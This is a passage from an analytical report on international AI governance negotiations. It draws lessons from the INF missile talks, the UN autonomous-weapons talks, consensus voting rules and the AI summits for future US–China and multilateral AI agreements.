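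Zartman admits that the theory also makes early diplomacy to prevent a disaster look unpromising, because a conflict usually has to get worse before it ripens. Pain can also harden a government's position, as when Iran saw American pressure during the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981 as a reason to resist. Zartman finds few examples of an attractive opportunity bringing parties together without a painful deadlock. He thinks such opportunities matter more later, because parties that negotiate only to escape pain tend to reach unstable agreements.

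A newer version of ripeness theory treats readiness as a matter of degree. According to GSDRC's summary, each person's readiness depends on how much they want to end the conflict and how optimistic they are about talks, and a conflict is riper when a broader group of people on both sides is ready. This version fits the United States and China better. Officials in both countries seem ready to discuss keeping powerful models away from criminals. Far fewer are ready to discuss limits on development, since many in Washington still expect to win the AI race.

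Chester Crocker, the American diplomat who mediated between Angola and South Africa in the 1980s, insisted that mediators should not walk away from a conflict that isn't yet ripe for settlement. They can keep a channel open, suggest loose ideas and basic principles, and work out which issues the parties could settle. These are useful tasks for an AI forum whose members aren't ready to negotiate.

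### The missile talks of 1983 to 1987

In 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three nuclear warheads that could reach all of Western Europe. NATO responded in December 1979 by deciding to install 572 American missiles from late 1983 and to negotiate in the meantime. The talks that opened in Geneva in 1981 therefore had a publicly known deadline.

The United States proposed that neither side should have any such missiles. All the Soviet proposals would have kept a large SS-20 force and allowed no new American missiles. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1988) describes late offers from both sides. In October 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, offered to reduce the SS-20s in Europe to about 140 launchers with 420 warheads. On 15 November the United States proposed a worldwide limit of 420 warheads for each country.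 The number was the same, but Andropov's offer would still have left the United States with none, because he counted British and French weapons as the Western share.

The first American missiles arrived that month, and the Soviet delegation walked out on 23 November. According to the Reagan Library (1983), President Ronald Reagan said the same day that the United States was ready "to resume the talks at once". Parallel talks on long-range weapons stopped in December. The American negotiator in those talks recalls in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the delegation went home for Christmas with no return date in mind.

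Both countries kept deploying missiles. In the year after the walkout, the Soviet Union started more than ten new SS-20 bases, the most in any year. The United States had 118 missiles in place by the end of March 1985.

In June 1984 the Soviet Union proposed talks on weapons in space because it was worried about the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The United States accepted but wanted to discuss nuclear missiles as well, and Moscow refused. In September Reagan proposed "umbrella talks" covering all these subjects. On 22 November, just over two weeks after he won re-election, the two governments agreed to negotiate. In January 1985 Shultz and Gromyko settled on three parallel sets of talks, on long-range weapons, intermediate-range missiles, and defence and space. The talks opened on 12 March, nearly 16 months after the walkout. The Soviet leader Konstantin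 Chernenko had died two days earlier, and Mikhail Gorbachev had just replaced him.

*Protecting U.S. Interests at the Geneva Umbrella Talks*, a 1985 Heritage Foundation paper, had warned Americans not to "confuse the process of talking with substantive progress". For about two years after the return to Geneva, that warning looked justified. At a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to a deal on missiles but could not agree on space defences. On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev dropped the link between the two subjects. The Americans presented a draft treaty four days later, and the Soviet delegation presented its own on 27 April.

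The negotiators also had to deal with Soviet missiles aimed at Asia and older Pershing I missiles in West Germany, according to *The INF Treaty, Part II* (2016) from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty on 8 December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles under the treaty and the United States destroyed 846, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019).

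### What changed between the walkout and the treaty

The first change was the deployment of the American missiles. American Foreign Relations' *Superpower Diplomacy* argues that neither side had enough reason to compromise before then, because protests in Western Europe had made it uncertain whether the missiles would ever arrive. Once they were in place, the Soviet walkout had failed. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency credits Western persistence for the Soviets' return to the talks. The agency wrote its overview for senators who were considering the treaty, so it had a strong reason to make American policy look good, but the sequence of events supports its explanation.

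Reagan's re-election also meant that Moscow could not simply wait for another president. In The Foreign Service Journal (2016), Shultz says the United States resumed the talks "from a position of strength" and notes that this was before Gorbachev took power.

The wider agenda let the Soviet Union return to talks without openly accepting the new missiles. Its negotiators had said they would not return until the dispute over those missiles was resolved, but in January 1985 they could return to discuss space instead. The American side had not wanted to discuss space defences but agreed to, partly to avoid blame for a failure. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the American instructions for the Geneva meeting included "keeping the onus on Moscow to resume serious negotiations".

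Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain why the talks resumed, because both governments had agreed to resume them before he took office. He played a much larger part in the treaty, which ADST's *The INF Treaty, Part III* (2016) attributes to NATO's unity and to his realisation that having no missiles on either side was better than facing the American ones.

The deployments and the wider agenda probably brought the negotiators back, and the new leader then made an agreement possible. This fits Zartman's theory fairly well, with a painful deadlock at the start and a more attractive future at the end. But an observer in December 1983 could hardly have predicted it, and the change was partly due to chance, since Andropov and Chernenko died within 13 months of each other.

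Adding space weapons to the agenda helped bring the Soviet Union back to arms talks, but the issue later held up the treaty on intermediate-range missiles until Gorbachev separated the two again. Export controls on chips could have a similar effect on AI talks between the United States and China. Adding them to the agenda might restart a stalled dialogue, but it could also delay a modest agreement on incidents until the two countries settle their dispute over chips.

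### What a delay costs in AI

The summits in New Delhi in February 2026 and Geneva in June 2027 are about 16 months apart, which is about as long as the break in the missile talks. The United States installed about a fifth of its planned missiles during that break, so the negotiating positions from 1983 still roughly fit the situation when the delegates returned, but AI changes much faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/9) over m months. This is a 2.5-fold rise over 12 months, which matches the yearly rate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and a 3.4-fold rise over the 16 months between the New Delhi and Geneva summits. If the summit in the United Arab Emirates takes place a year after Geneva, the computing power sold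 each quarter will have grown 8.6-fold in the 28 months since New Delhi.

The gaps between summits have also lengthened, from about six months between Bletchley Park and Seoul to nine before Paris, 12 before New Delhi and 16 before Geneva.

If governments had hired enough inspectors in February 2026 to track all the AI computing power sold in a quarter, the same staff could track only about 29% (1/3.4) of a quarter's sales by June 2027, unless better chips made the work easier. By then, a threshold meant to catch only exceptional data centres would also catch many ordinary ones. If governments had paused development in the meantime, they would also have less time to respond after a rival cheated.

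Epoch AI's figure covers only new sales, not all the chips in use, and it measures what those chips could do at full speed. *AI Chip Sales* converts each type of chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common chip from 2023, by comparing how many calculations each can perform. Most of this computing power probably does not go to the most advanced AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The largest single data centre may be a better guide to what one company can train, and Epoch AI finds that the record size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would grow 4.9-fold between the two summits.

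The figure also ignores better algorithms. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, these would be equivalent to a 4.3-fold increase in chips over 16 months. Combined with the growth in sales, that makes a nearly 15-fold increase in effective computing power. The figure leaves out some reasons for less concern, too. Researchers make progress on safety, and AI does not become more dangerous in proportion to computing power. Growth may be slowing, although Epoch AI says the evidence for this is not statistically significant.

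The rise in computing power during a delay shows how much the problem has changed, but the delay does harm only if governments could have used the time. If the Geneva summit had been held earlier with the same modest aims, it would probably have produced much the same declaration.

### Waiting for a better text

The case for waiting is that a weak agreement can be hard to replace. Once governments have signed something, they can say they have dealt with the subject, and companies build their plans around the rules. The missile talks are good evidence for this view. If the two countries had compromised on about 420 warheads in November 1983, SS-20s might have stayed in Europe for many years, whereas four years later both sides agreed to eliminate missiles of this kind.

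But that result depended on a new Soviet leader, whom nobody could have planned for, and both countries deployed more missiles while they waited. In the shipping talks, a year's delay left supporters of a carbon charge with a weaker text than they had started with. In AI, delay is more likely to help the companies and governments that want fewer limits, because they can keep building in the meantime.

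Those who want talks to continue argue that the work is hard to restart once people have left it. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* argued this after the Paris summit of February 2025, which sidelined the scientific report on AI risks and did not follow up on the safety promises companies had made in Seoul. The commentary suggested that future summits have one track for the risks of the most advanced AI and another for its benefits, and that governments could set up a new forum if that failed. It pointed to a 1955 conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of nuclear energy, where technical exchanges between Cold War rivals helped lead to a lasting forum.

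Governments can keep meeting without signing a weak text. How long they should withhold their signatures depends on the kind of text. There is little to gain by delaying a summit declaration for better wording, because it binds nobody and the next host can ignore it. A treaty or the mandate of a permanent body is much harder to change, so a few more months of work could be worthwhile. Drafters can reduce the risk of being stuck with bad terms by giving any number in the text an early review date. With chip sales growing 2.5-fold a year, a computing threshold would need a review at least once a year.

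### The calendar for 2027 and 2028

| Date | Meeting or deadline | What might come of it |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | G20 summit, Miami | Discussion of British proposals for technical standards |
| 3–4 May 2027 | UN Global Dialogue, New York | "Common understandings" on priorities |
| 21–22 June 2027 | AI summit, Geneva | A joint declaration |
| September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | Use of the common understandings from New York |
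| 23 November 2027 | End of the year that António Guterres set | A framework for managing AI risks |
| 27–28 November 2027 | G20 summit, Manchester | The Manchester Compact |
| 2028 | AI summit, United Arab Emirates | A further version of the Geneva declaration |

The UN Dialogue has the clearest task, because its common understandings are meant to inform the September review, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The Dialogue's new co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, would need a draft before the May session, because two days is too little time to write one.

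Switzerland has kept its ambitions for the Geneva summit low. Blick, a Swiss newspaper, reports a budget of six million francs, modest compared with earlier summits. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, says he does not want to negotiate anything unfinished. He hopes for a joint declaration that governments would develop further a year later. Switzerland is mainly inviting AI ministers rather than heads of government. Keystone-SDA's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen* reports that members of parliament from all six political groups have asked for more money and verifiable results. Ministers could achieve more than heads of government if they arrive with instructions to agree on a text, but Rösti wants to leave most standards to companies.

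Britain has the most ambitious plan. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and wants the members to agree on a Manchester Compact on AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. And AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Governments could turn reporting and outside checks into commitments that others can verify, but the proposal does not yet have the deadlines and definitions this would require.

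Burnham acknowledges that the world can't wait until the November summit to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit, so officials could start on them almost a year earlier. The main obstacle is probably Donald Trump. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Two months later he announced "joint guardrails" with China, which suggests that his position can change, but he has not said he would accept rules from a larger group.

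Guterres's deadline is the weakest date on the list, and no government has to answer for missing it. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, he called on countries to develop a framework for AI risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). By the close of the summit, the joint appeal was only for countries to "begin discussions", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. He promised to recommend the subject to his successor, whom member states had not yet chosen, according to Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework*.

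With this many meetings ahead, governments have little need to set a new date for returning to the subject, but they do need a text they can carry from one meeting to the next. If the co-chairs agree on wording by May, Swiss officials will have about seven weeks to work with it before the Geneva meeting, and British officials will have almost seven months before the one in Manchester, though neither host has to use it.

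## How do membership and voting rules affect a return to substance?

Even when governments carry a draft from one meeting to the next, anyone entitled to block it can still do so. The UN talks on autonomous weapons are the best AI example, because they have had a chair, a mandate and regular meetings for most of a decade, and a draft since 2024. Most of the 128 parties want to negotiate a treaty, but the group normally decides by consensus, and a few governments have used that rule to keep negotiations from starting.

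### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. Unpaid dues delayed the first session of their expert group in 2017. By 2019 the group had agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for the use of these weapons, but the principles are not binding.

At the review conference of December 2021, many governments wanted to start treaty negotiations. Russia, the United States and others resisted, and the conference sent the subject back to the experts, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Switzerland complained afterwards that some countries had abused the consensus rule.

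The 2023 mandate was more specific, asking the group to formulate elements of an instrument. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined governments' proposals into a "rolling text", which he revised as the talks went on. He later told a preparatory committee that the group had spent 30 days meeting formally over three years, and that the draft had helped delegates move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). An interim version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), recorded provisional agreement on some wording, on the understanding that no part had consensus until the whole did.

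The draft also gave supporters of a treaty a specific text to back. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later 76 countries backed a move to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members (Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026)).

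#### The last day in September

The group finished its report overnight on 4–5 September 2026. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the document, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation. The UN had switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

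They removed a requirement that humans review AI-selected targets before an attack and wording that weapons must be predictable and reliable. Human Rights Watch adds that the final version dropped ethical considerations, traceability and any mention of how countries design and develop the weapons. The final version also refers only to international humanitarian law, the rules that govern fighting, while earlier drafts referred to international law in general.

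Still, all the parties agreed on a description of the weapons after years of trying, and accepted that following the law requires human control and judgement. Austria told the preparatory committee that the result was well below its expectations but that the common ground was "no minor feat". Both comments seem right, since the United States and Russia got most of the cuts they wanted and in return accepted a text on human control that they could have blocked.

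#### What governments wanted next

The expert group's report left the next mandate to the review conference in November. Governments had already stated their positions, mostly at the preparatory committee in September.

| Government | Next step it wanted | Main reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Negotiations on a binding agreement | Years of discussion had already produced a basis for one |
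| Switzerland | Negotiations | A binding instrument, perhaps combined with political commitments |
| South Africa | Negotiations | The talks should stay inside the convention |
| France | Negotiations, if others agreed | The mandate had to win consensus |
| India | More time to deliberate | The technology is changing and countries face different threats |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | It did not say what the mandate should contain |
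| United States | Five years to draft non-binding guidelines | Legal and technical questions needed more expert work |
| Russia | More discussion | Existing law is enough, and the weapons may have advantages |

KCLU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports the American timetable. Campaigners wanted a much faster one, with one year to negotiate a treaty (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

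In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The vote could not start negotiations in Geneva, because the convention's parties make their own decisions there.

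#### The November conference

The conference opened on 16 November and stopped before noon. Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate, so the parties could not adopt an agenda. The president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still looking for a solution six hours later. Campaigners suspected that Russia wanted to avoid criticism of its conduct in Ukraine. The dispute used up time in a five-day meeting. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said afterwards that procedural disagreements had kept the conference from reviewing how countries apply the convention, Anews reports.

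Nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, according to a Swissinfo report reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The United States and others opposed a mandate to negotiate one. Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the parties replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Other accounts give the replacement as "elaborate". The expert group may recommend whether the instrument it draws up over the next two years should be legally binding.

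The two-year period is closer to the campaigners' timetable than to the American one. The United States and Russia did better on substance, because they can take part for two years without having agreed that the result will be binding. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said after the conference that technology was moving faster than diplomacy (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)).

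| Requirement | Expert group, 2024–2026 | Expert group under the new mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate to decide something | Partly; it could agree on elements, whatever their later use | Mostly; it can draw up an instrument, but the parties decide on its legal force |
| Text to amend | Yes, from 2024 | Yes, the elements from September 2026 |
| Authority to agree | Yes, for non-binding wording | Probably for wording; no sign that American or Russian delegates may accept binding rules |
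| Means of checking | None | None so far |

No other AI forum comes as close to passing the four-part test. The test's last requirement will probably be the hardest to meet. A drone that needs a human command to fire can look identical to one that doesn't, and an army can switch between the two with a software update. Records of how a weapon chose its target would help investigators after an attack, but the wording on traceability was among the cuts in September.

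### What it takes for 128 countries to agree

Consensus is easier to reach than unanimous support because governments that dislike a text can stay silent instead of objecting. But the number of parties still matters a great deal.

Suppose each of the 128 parties accepts a text with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is p^128, which is about 28% if p is 99% and 53% if p is 99.5%. For a 90% chance, the drafters would need a text that each party accepts with a probability of about 99.92%.

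A text is far more likely to pass by majority vote than by consensus. If each of the 128 countries has only a 60% chance of accepting it, at least 65 will accept it about 99% of the time, while the chance of consensus is practically zero.

Countries follow allies and regional groups rather than deciding entirely on their own, and a government with mild doubts may keep quiet if it would be the only one to object. If the 128 parties voted as eight solid blocs, each with a 99% chance of accepting, consensus would succeed 92% of the time. Doubts are also spread unevenly. If 125 parties were certain to accept and the other three each had an even chance and decided independently, consensus would succeed only one time in eight. The autonomous weapons talks are closer to this second case, as the General Assembly's lopsided vote showed.

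The probabilities also change while delegates negotiate. Drafters rewrite a text to satisfy the most reluctant country, so a government can win concessions by threatening to object, without ever objecting. That is roughly what happened in September. The formula treats the text as fixed, so it overstates the risk that talks will fail and leaves out the risk that they will succeed with a much weaker text.

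Japan, South Korea and India defend the convention as a forum partly because the main military powers belong to it. They have a point, since a rule that the United States and Russia helped write is more likely to affect their armies than one they voted against. In 1995 the parties agreed by consensus to ban blinding laser weapons, but few armies depended on such lasers, whereas several are already building or using weapons with some autonomy.

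A few countries can also stop a decision under rules other than consensus. In Cali in 2024, the biodiversity conference had to stop because so many delegates had gone home that it no longer had a quorum.

### Ways round a block

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have several alternatives to waiting for consensus. Each bypasses objectors at a different stage, but none can force an unwilling country to join the resulting treaty.

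#### Article 8

The convention allows negotiations to start without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that under article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and the UN Secretary-General then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every country, including those outside the convention.

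A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and 70 have already said they support negotiations. But supporting negotiations in general is easier than signing a letter that overrides the United States and Russia. Panama raised article 8 at the preparatory committee, while France said it wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

The objectors could also try to block a protocol at the end of the talks. Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which delegates adopted by consensus in 1980. A majority can open the talks, but opponents who attended would have a good argument that it couldn't adopt a protocol alone.

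#### The landmine treaty

Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often cite the 1997 ban on anti-personnel landmines. In May 1996 the parties to the same convention tightened its rules on mines but could not agree on a ban. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised other governments by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign a ban before the end of 1997.

Countries had to endorse the aim of a total ban on anti-personnel mines before they could join the negotiations. They met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for its mines in Korea, but the other countries refused, and the United States stayed out of the treaty. In December, 122 countries signed it. The negotiators moved quickly because the governments that opposed a ban could no longer decide what it covered.

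The United States, Russia, China and India never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. KCLU notes that the United States still stopped deploying these mines over time and reduced its stockpile, so the treaty may have influenced a country it did not bind. But in 2024 the United States gave anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. The treaty lasted well in peacetime without the major powers, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving it because of the threat from Russia.

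An AI weapons treaty would face this problem from the start. In 1997, most armies could give up landmines without losing much, and campaigners could point to the thousands of civilians mines killed or maimed each year. Autonomous drones may become much more important to winning a war than landmines were.

#### The General Assembly

Governments can also take a finished text from a blocked forum to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can adopt it. Australia did this with the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1996 after India had blocked it in Geneva. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria stopped a conference from adopting a treaty on the arms trade, and less than a week later the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

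This method works best when the text is complete and only a few countries object. It would not yet work for autonomous weapons, because the September text contains elements rather than treaty articles. If the experts produce a full draft by 2028 and two or three countries block it, the Assembly would be an obvious place to take it. But adoption does not bring a treaty into force. The Assembly adopted the test-ban treaty in 1996 over India's opposition, but the treaty cannot enter into force without India, which has never joined it.

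#### Two tracks on cybersecurity

In June 2017, a small UN group of government experts from 25 countries failed to agree on a report about how states should behave online. They disagreed mainly over how international law, including the right to self-defence, applies to cyberattacks. Cuba's expert argued publicly that the proposed wording would turn cyberspace into a battlefield.

The General Assembly restarted the talks in late 2018 with two rival resolutions. Russia proposed a working group open to all UN members, and the United States proposed another group of 25 experts. Both resolutions passed, though each sponsor voted against the other's. Neither government had to accept the other's choice of forum, although having two bodies on one subject looked wasteful. Many of the same countries sat in both groups, and in 2021 both produced reports by consensus.

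A second group open to all members later replaced the two tracks, and in July 2025 it adopted a final report that led to a permanent body, according to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*. The wider membership gave the talks a lasting forum but did less for their substance, because governments mostly reaffirmed voluntary norms from 2015 and still disagree about how the law applies.

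Talks on civilian AI already have something like two tracks, the US–China dialogue and the UN Global Dialogue. If one stalls, officials can continue in the other, but unlike the cyber negotiators, they have no agreed norms to rely on in either.

### How the AI summits kept meeting and lost their subject

No government can block an AI summit, because the host sets the agenda and guests choose whether to sign. The summits have therefore avoided the deadlocks of the weapons talks, but their rules don't require hosts to keep the original subject on the agenda.

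At Bletchley Park in 2023, governments discussed the most severe risks from advanced AI, including the loss of human control. The European Union and 28 countries, among them the United States and China, signed a declaration. The Seoul summit continued that work in 2024, with an interim scientific report and safety plans from more companies.

France then widened the agenda from safety to innovation and economic opportunity. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who took part, describes the result in the RUSI commentary *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment. Companies' safety plans, which had been part of the official programme in Seoul, came up only at events that outside organisations had hastily arranged in nearby hotels. Delegates heard in the opening address that they could dismiss existential risk (the danger that AI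 destroys humanity) as science fiction.

The Times reported that the United States had insisted that the declaration leave out existential risk, AI's effect on the environment, and the United Nations. A leaked draft mentioned the aims of Bletchley only in passing. The United States still refused to sign, and Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Britain did not sign either, saying that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

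The organisers had weakened the text without winning over the country that seems to have asked for the changes. The September weapons talks ended better in this respect, since the United States at least accepted the text it had diluted. The rules may be one reason. In Geneva, an American refusal would have blocked the whole document, including the parts the Americans liked, whereas in Paris about 60 other countries could sign without the United States.

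Ó hÉigeartaigh blames a shift in political priorities and thinks safety advocates had underestimated it. That is a better explanation than the summit format alone, because France could have chosen a different agenda under the same rules. He advised against trying to make safety central again at the next summit, in India, and proposed a separate process with fewer aims to deal with security risks. American officials might accept that more readily, since it would not involve broad rules for the rest of the economy.

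#### The Paris Call

A smaller group returned to the topic of safety in November 2026. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

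Keeping a group small doesn't necessarily make its members ambitious. With only six governments involved, the drafters did not have to satisfy any of the countries that had resisted safety language in Paris. They still produced commitments that outsiders can hardly check, because "where appropriate" lets those who would be tested decide whether testing is appropriate. Perhaps the companies wanted flexibility, or the governments hoped that others would join later.

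### Does wider membership make agreements shallower?

Researchers call an agreement deep if it requires members to do much more than they would have done anyway. Depth might fall as membership grows. Suppose five governments are negotiating a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents, and the shortest deadlines they would accept are two, seven, 30, 60 and 90 days. If all five must follow the same rule, the shortest deadline they could agree on is 90 days. If only the first three take part, it is 30 days, and with only the first two it is seven.

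The economist Scott Barrett reached a similar conclusion in 1994 with a model of environmental treaties that countries are free to leave. A treaty could keep many members only when cooperation was little better than each country acting alone. When the possible gains were large, countries were more tempted to let others do the work, and few stayed.

In 1998 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an agreement ends up deeper if the keenest governments write the rules and admit others later than if everyone negotiates at the start. In the example, the first two countries could agree to report within seven days and let the third join once it could report that fast. The landmine negotiators did something similar by requiring participants to endorse a ban in advance.

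Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that the trade-off depends on everyone having the same obligations. If the five governments could each promise a different deadline, all of them could join without slowing the first two. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving developing countries ten extra years to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

Evidence from real treaties is more encouraging than the simplest models. In 2013 Thomas Bernauer and colleagues examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific obligations were associated with lower participation, but monitoring and enforcement were not. Treaties that offered assistance attracted more members. Governments ranked help with computing power and skills first in their submissions to the UN Global Dialogue, so an AI forum that offered such help might persuade more countries to accept reporting duties.

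These findings come from environmental treaties, so they are only a rough guide to AI. A country that stays out of a climate agreement makes it less effective, but the members' cuts still help. In an AI race, one country outside the agreement could develop the system that the others had agreed not to build.

### Rules without the United States and China

The most common objection to acting without the two leading AI powers is that the rules would not cover most of what they are meant to control. According to the UN Scientific Panel's figures, an agreement among all the other countries would cover only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers.

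AI100, a long-running Stanford University study of AI's effects on society, took a similar view in November 2026, in its first general report in five years. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Japan's Yomiuri, the researchers found that international talks had made no progress on AI safety and that countries could set effective rules only if the United States and China cooperated. They called the summits, treaties and declarations since 2023 fragmented, and said the declarations had no legal force or effect on behaviour. They also criticised both countries for treating AI as a contest they had to win, and doubted that either would follow any rules.

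That judgement is largely fair for the most advanced civilian models but too sweeping for military AI, where both countries accepted the text on human control in September. That text is not binding, however, and the two-year mandate that followed it came after the report.

Those who would go ahead anyway reply that countries can influence AI companies even if the companies train their models elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act applies to American and Chinese companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, and few large companies want to give up that market. A few countries also make equipment needed to produce advanced chips. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing circuits onto chips.

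This reply works best for products on sale. A company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, or builds it for an army, does not need European customers for it. The Dutch government has also mostly followed American policy in controlling ASML's exports, so it is unlikely to use those controls to restrain American companies. The other countries could therefore probably secure safety tests and incident reports for many commercial models, but they could not impose a pause on development.

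A forum limited to the United States and China would still have the problem of consensus, because either country could block any decision. If each independently had an even chance of accepting a proposal, both would accept it only a quarter of the time. Attendance also achieves little if the two delegations have come to discuss different things. That mismatch probably did more harm in Geneva in 2024 than Beijing's choice of ministry.

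A willing group might do better to start with duties that are useful even without the United States and China, such as reporting incidents to one another, and to write the terms so that both could join later. The group should leave limits on the most advanced AI to talks that include both countries, because a country that restrained itself while those two carried on would give up the benefits and gain very little safety.
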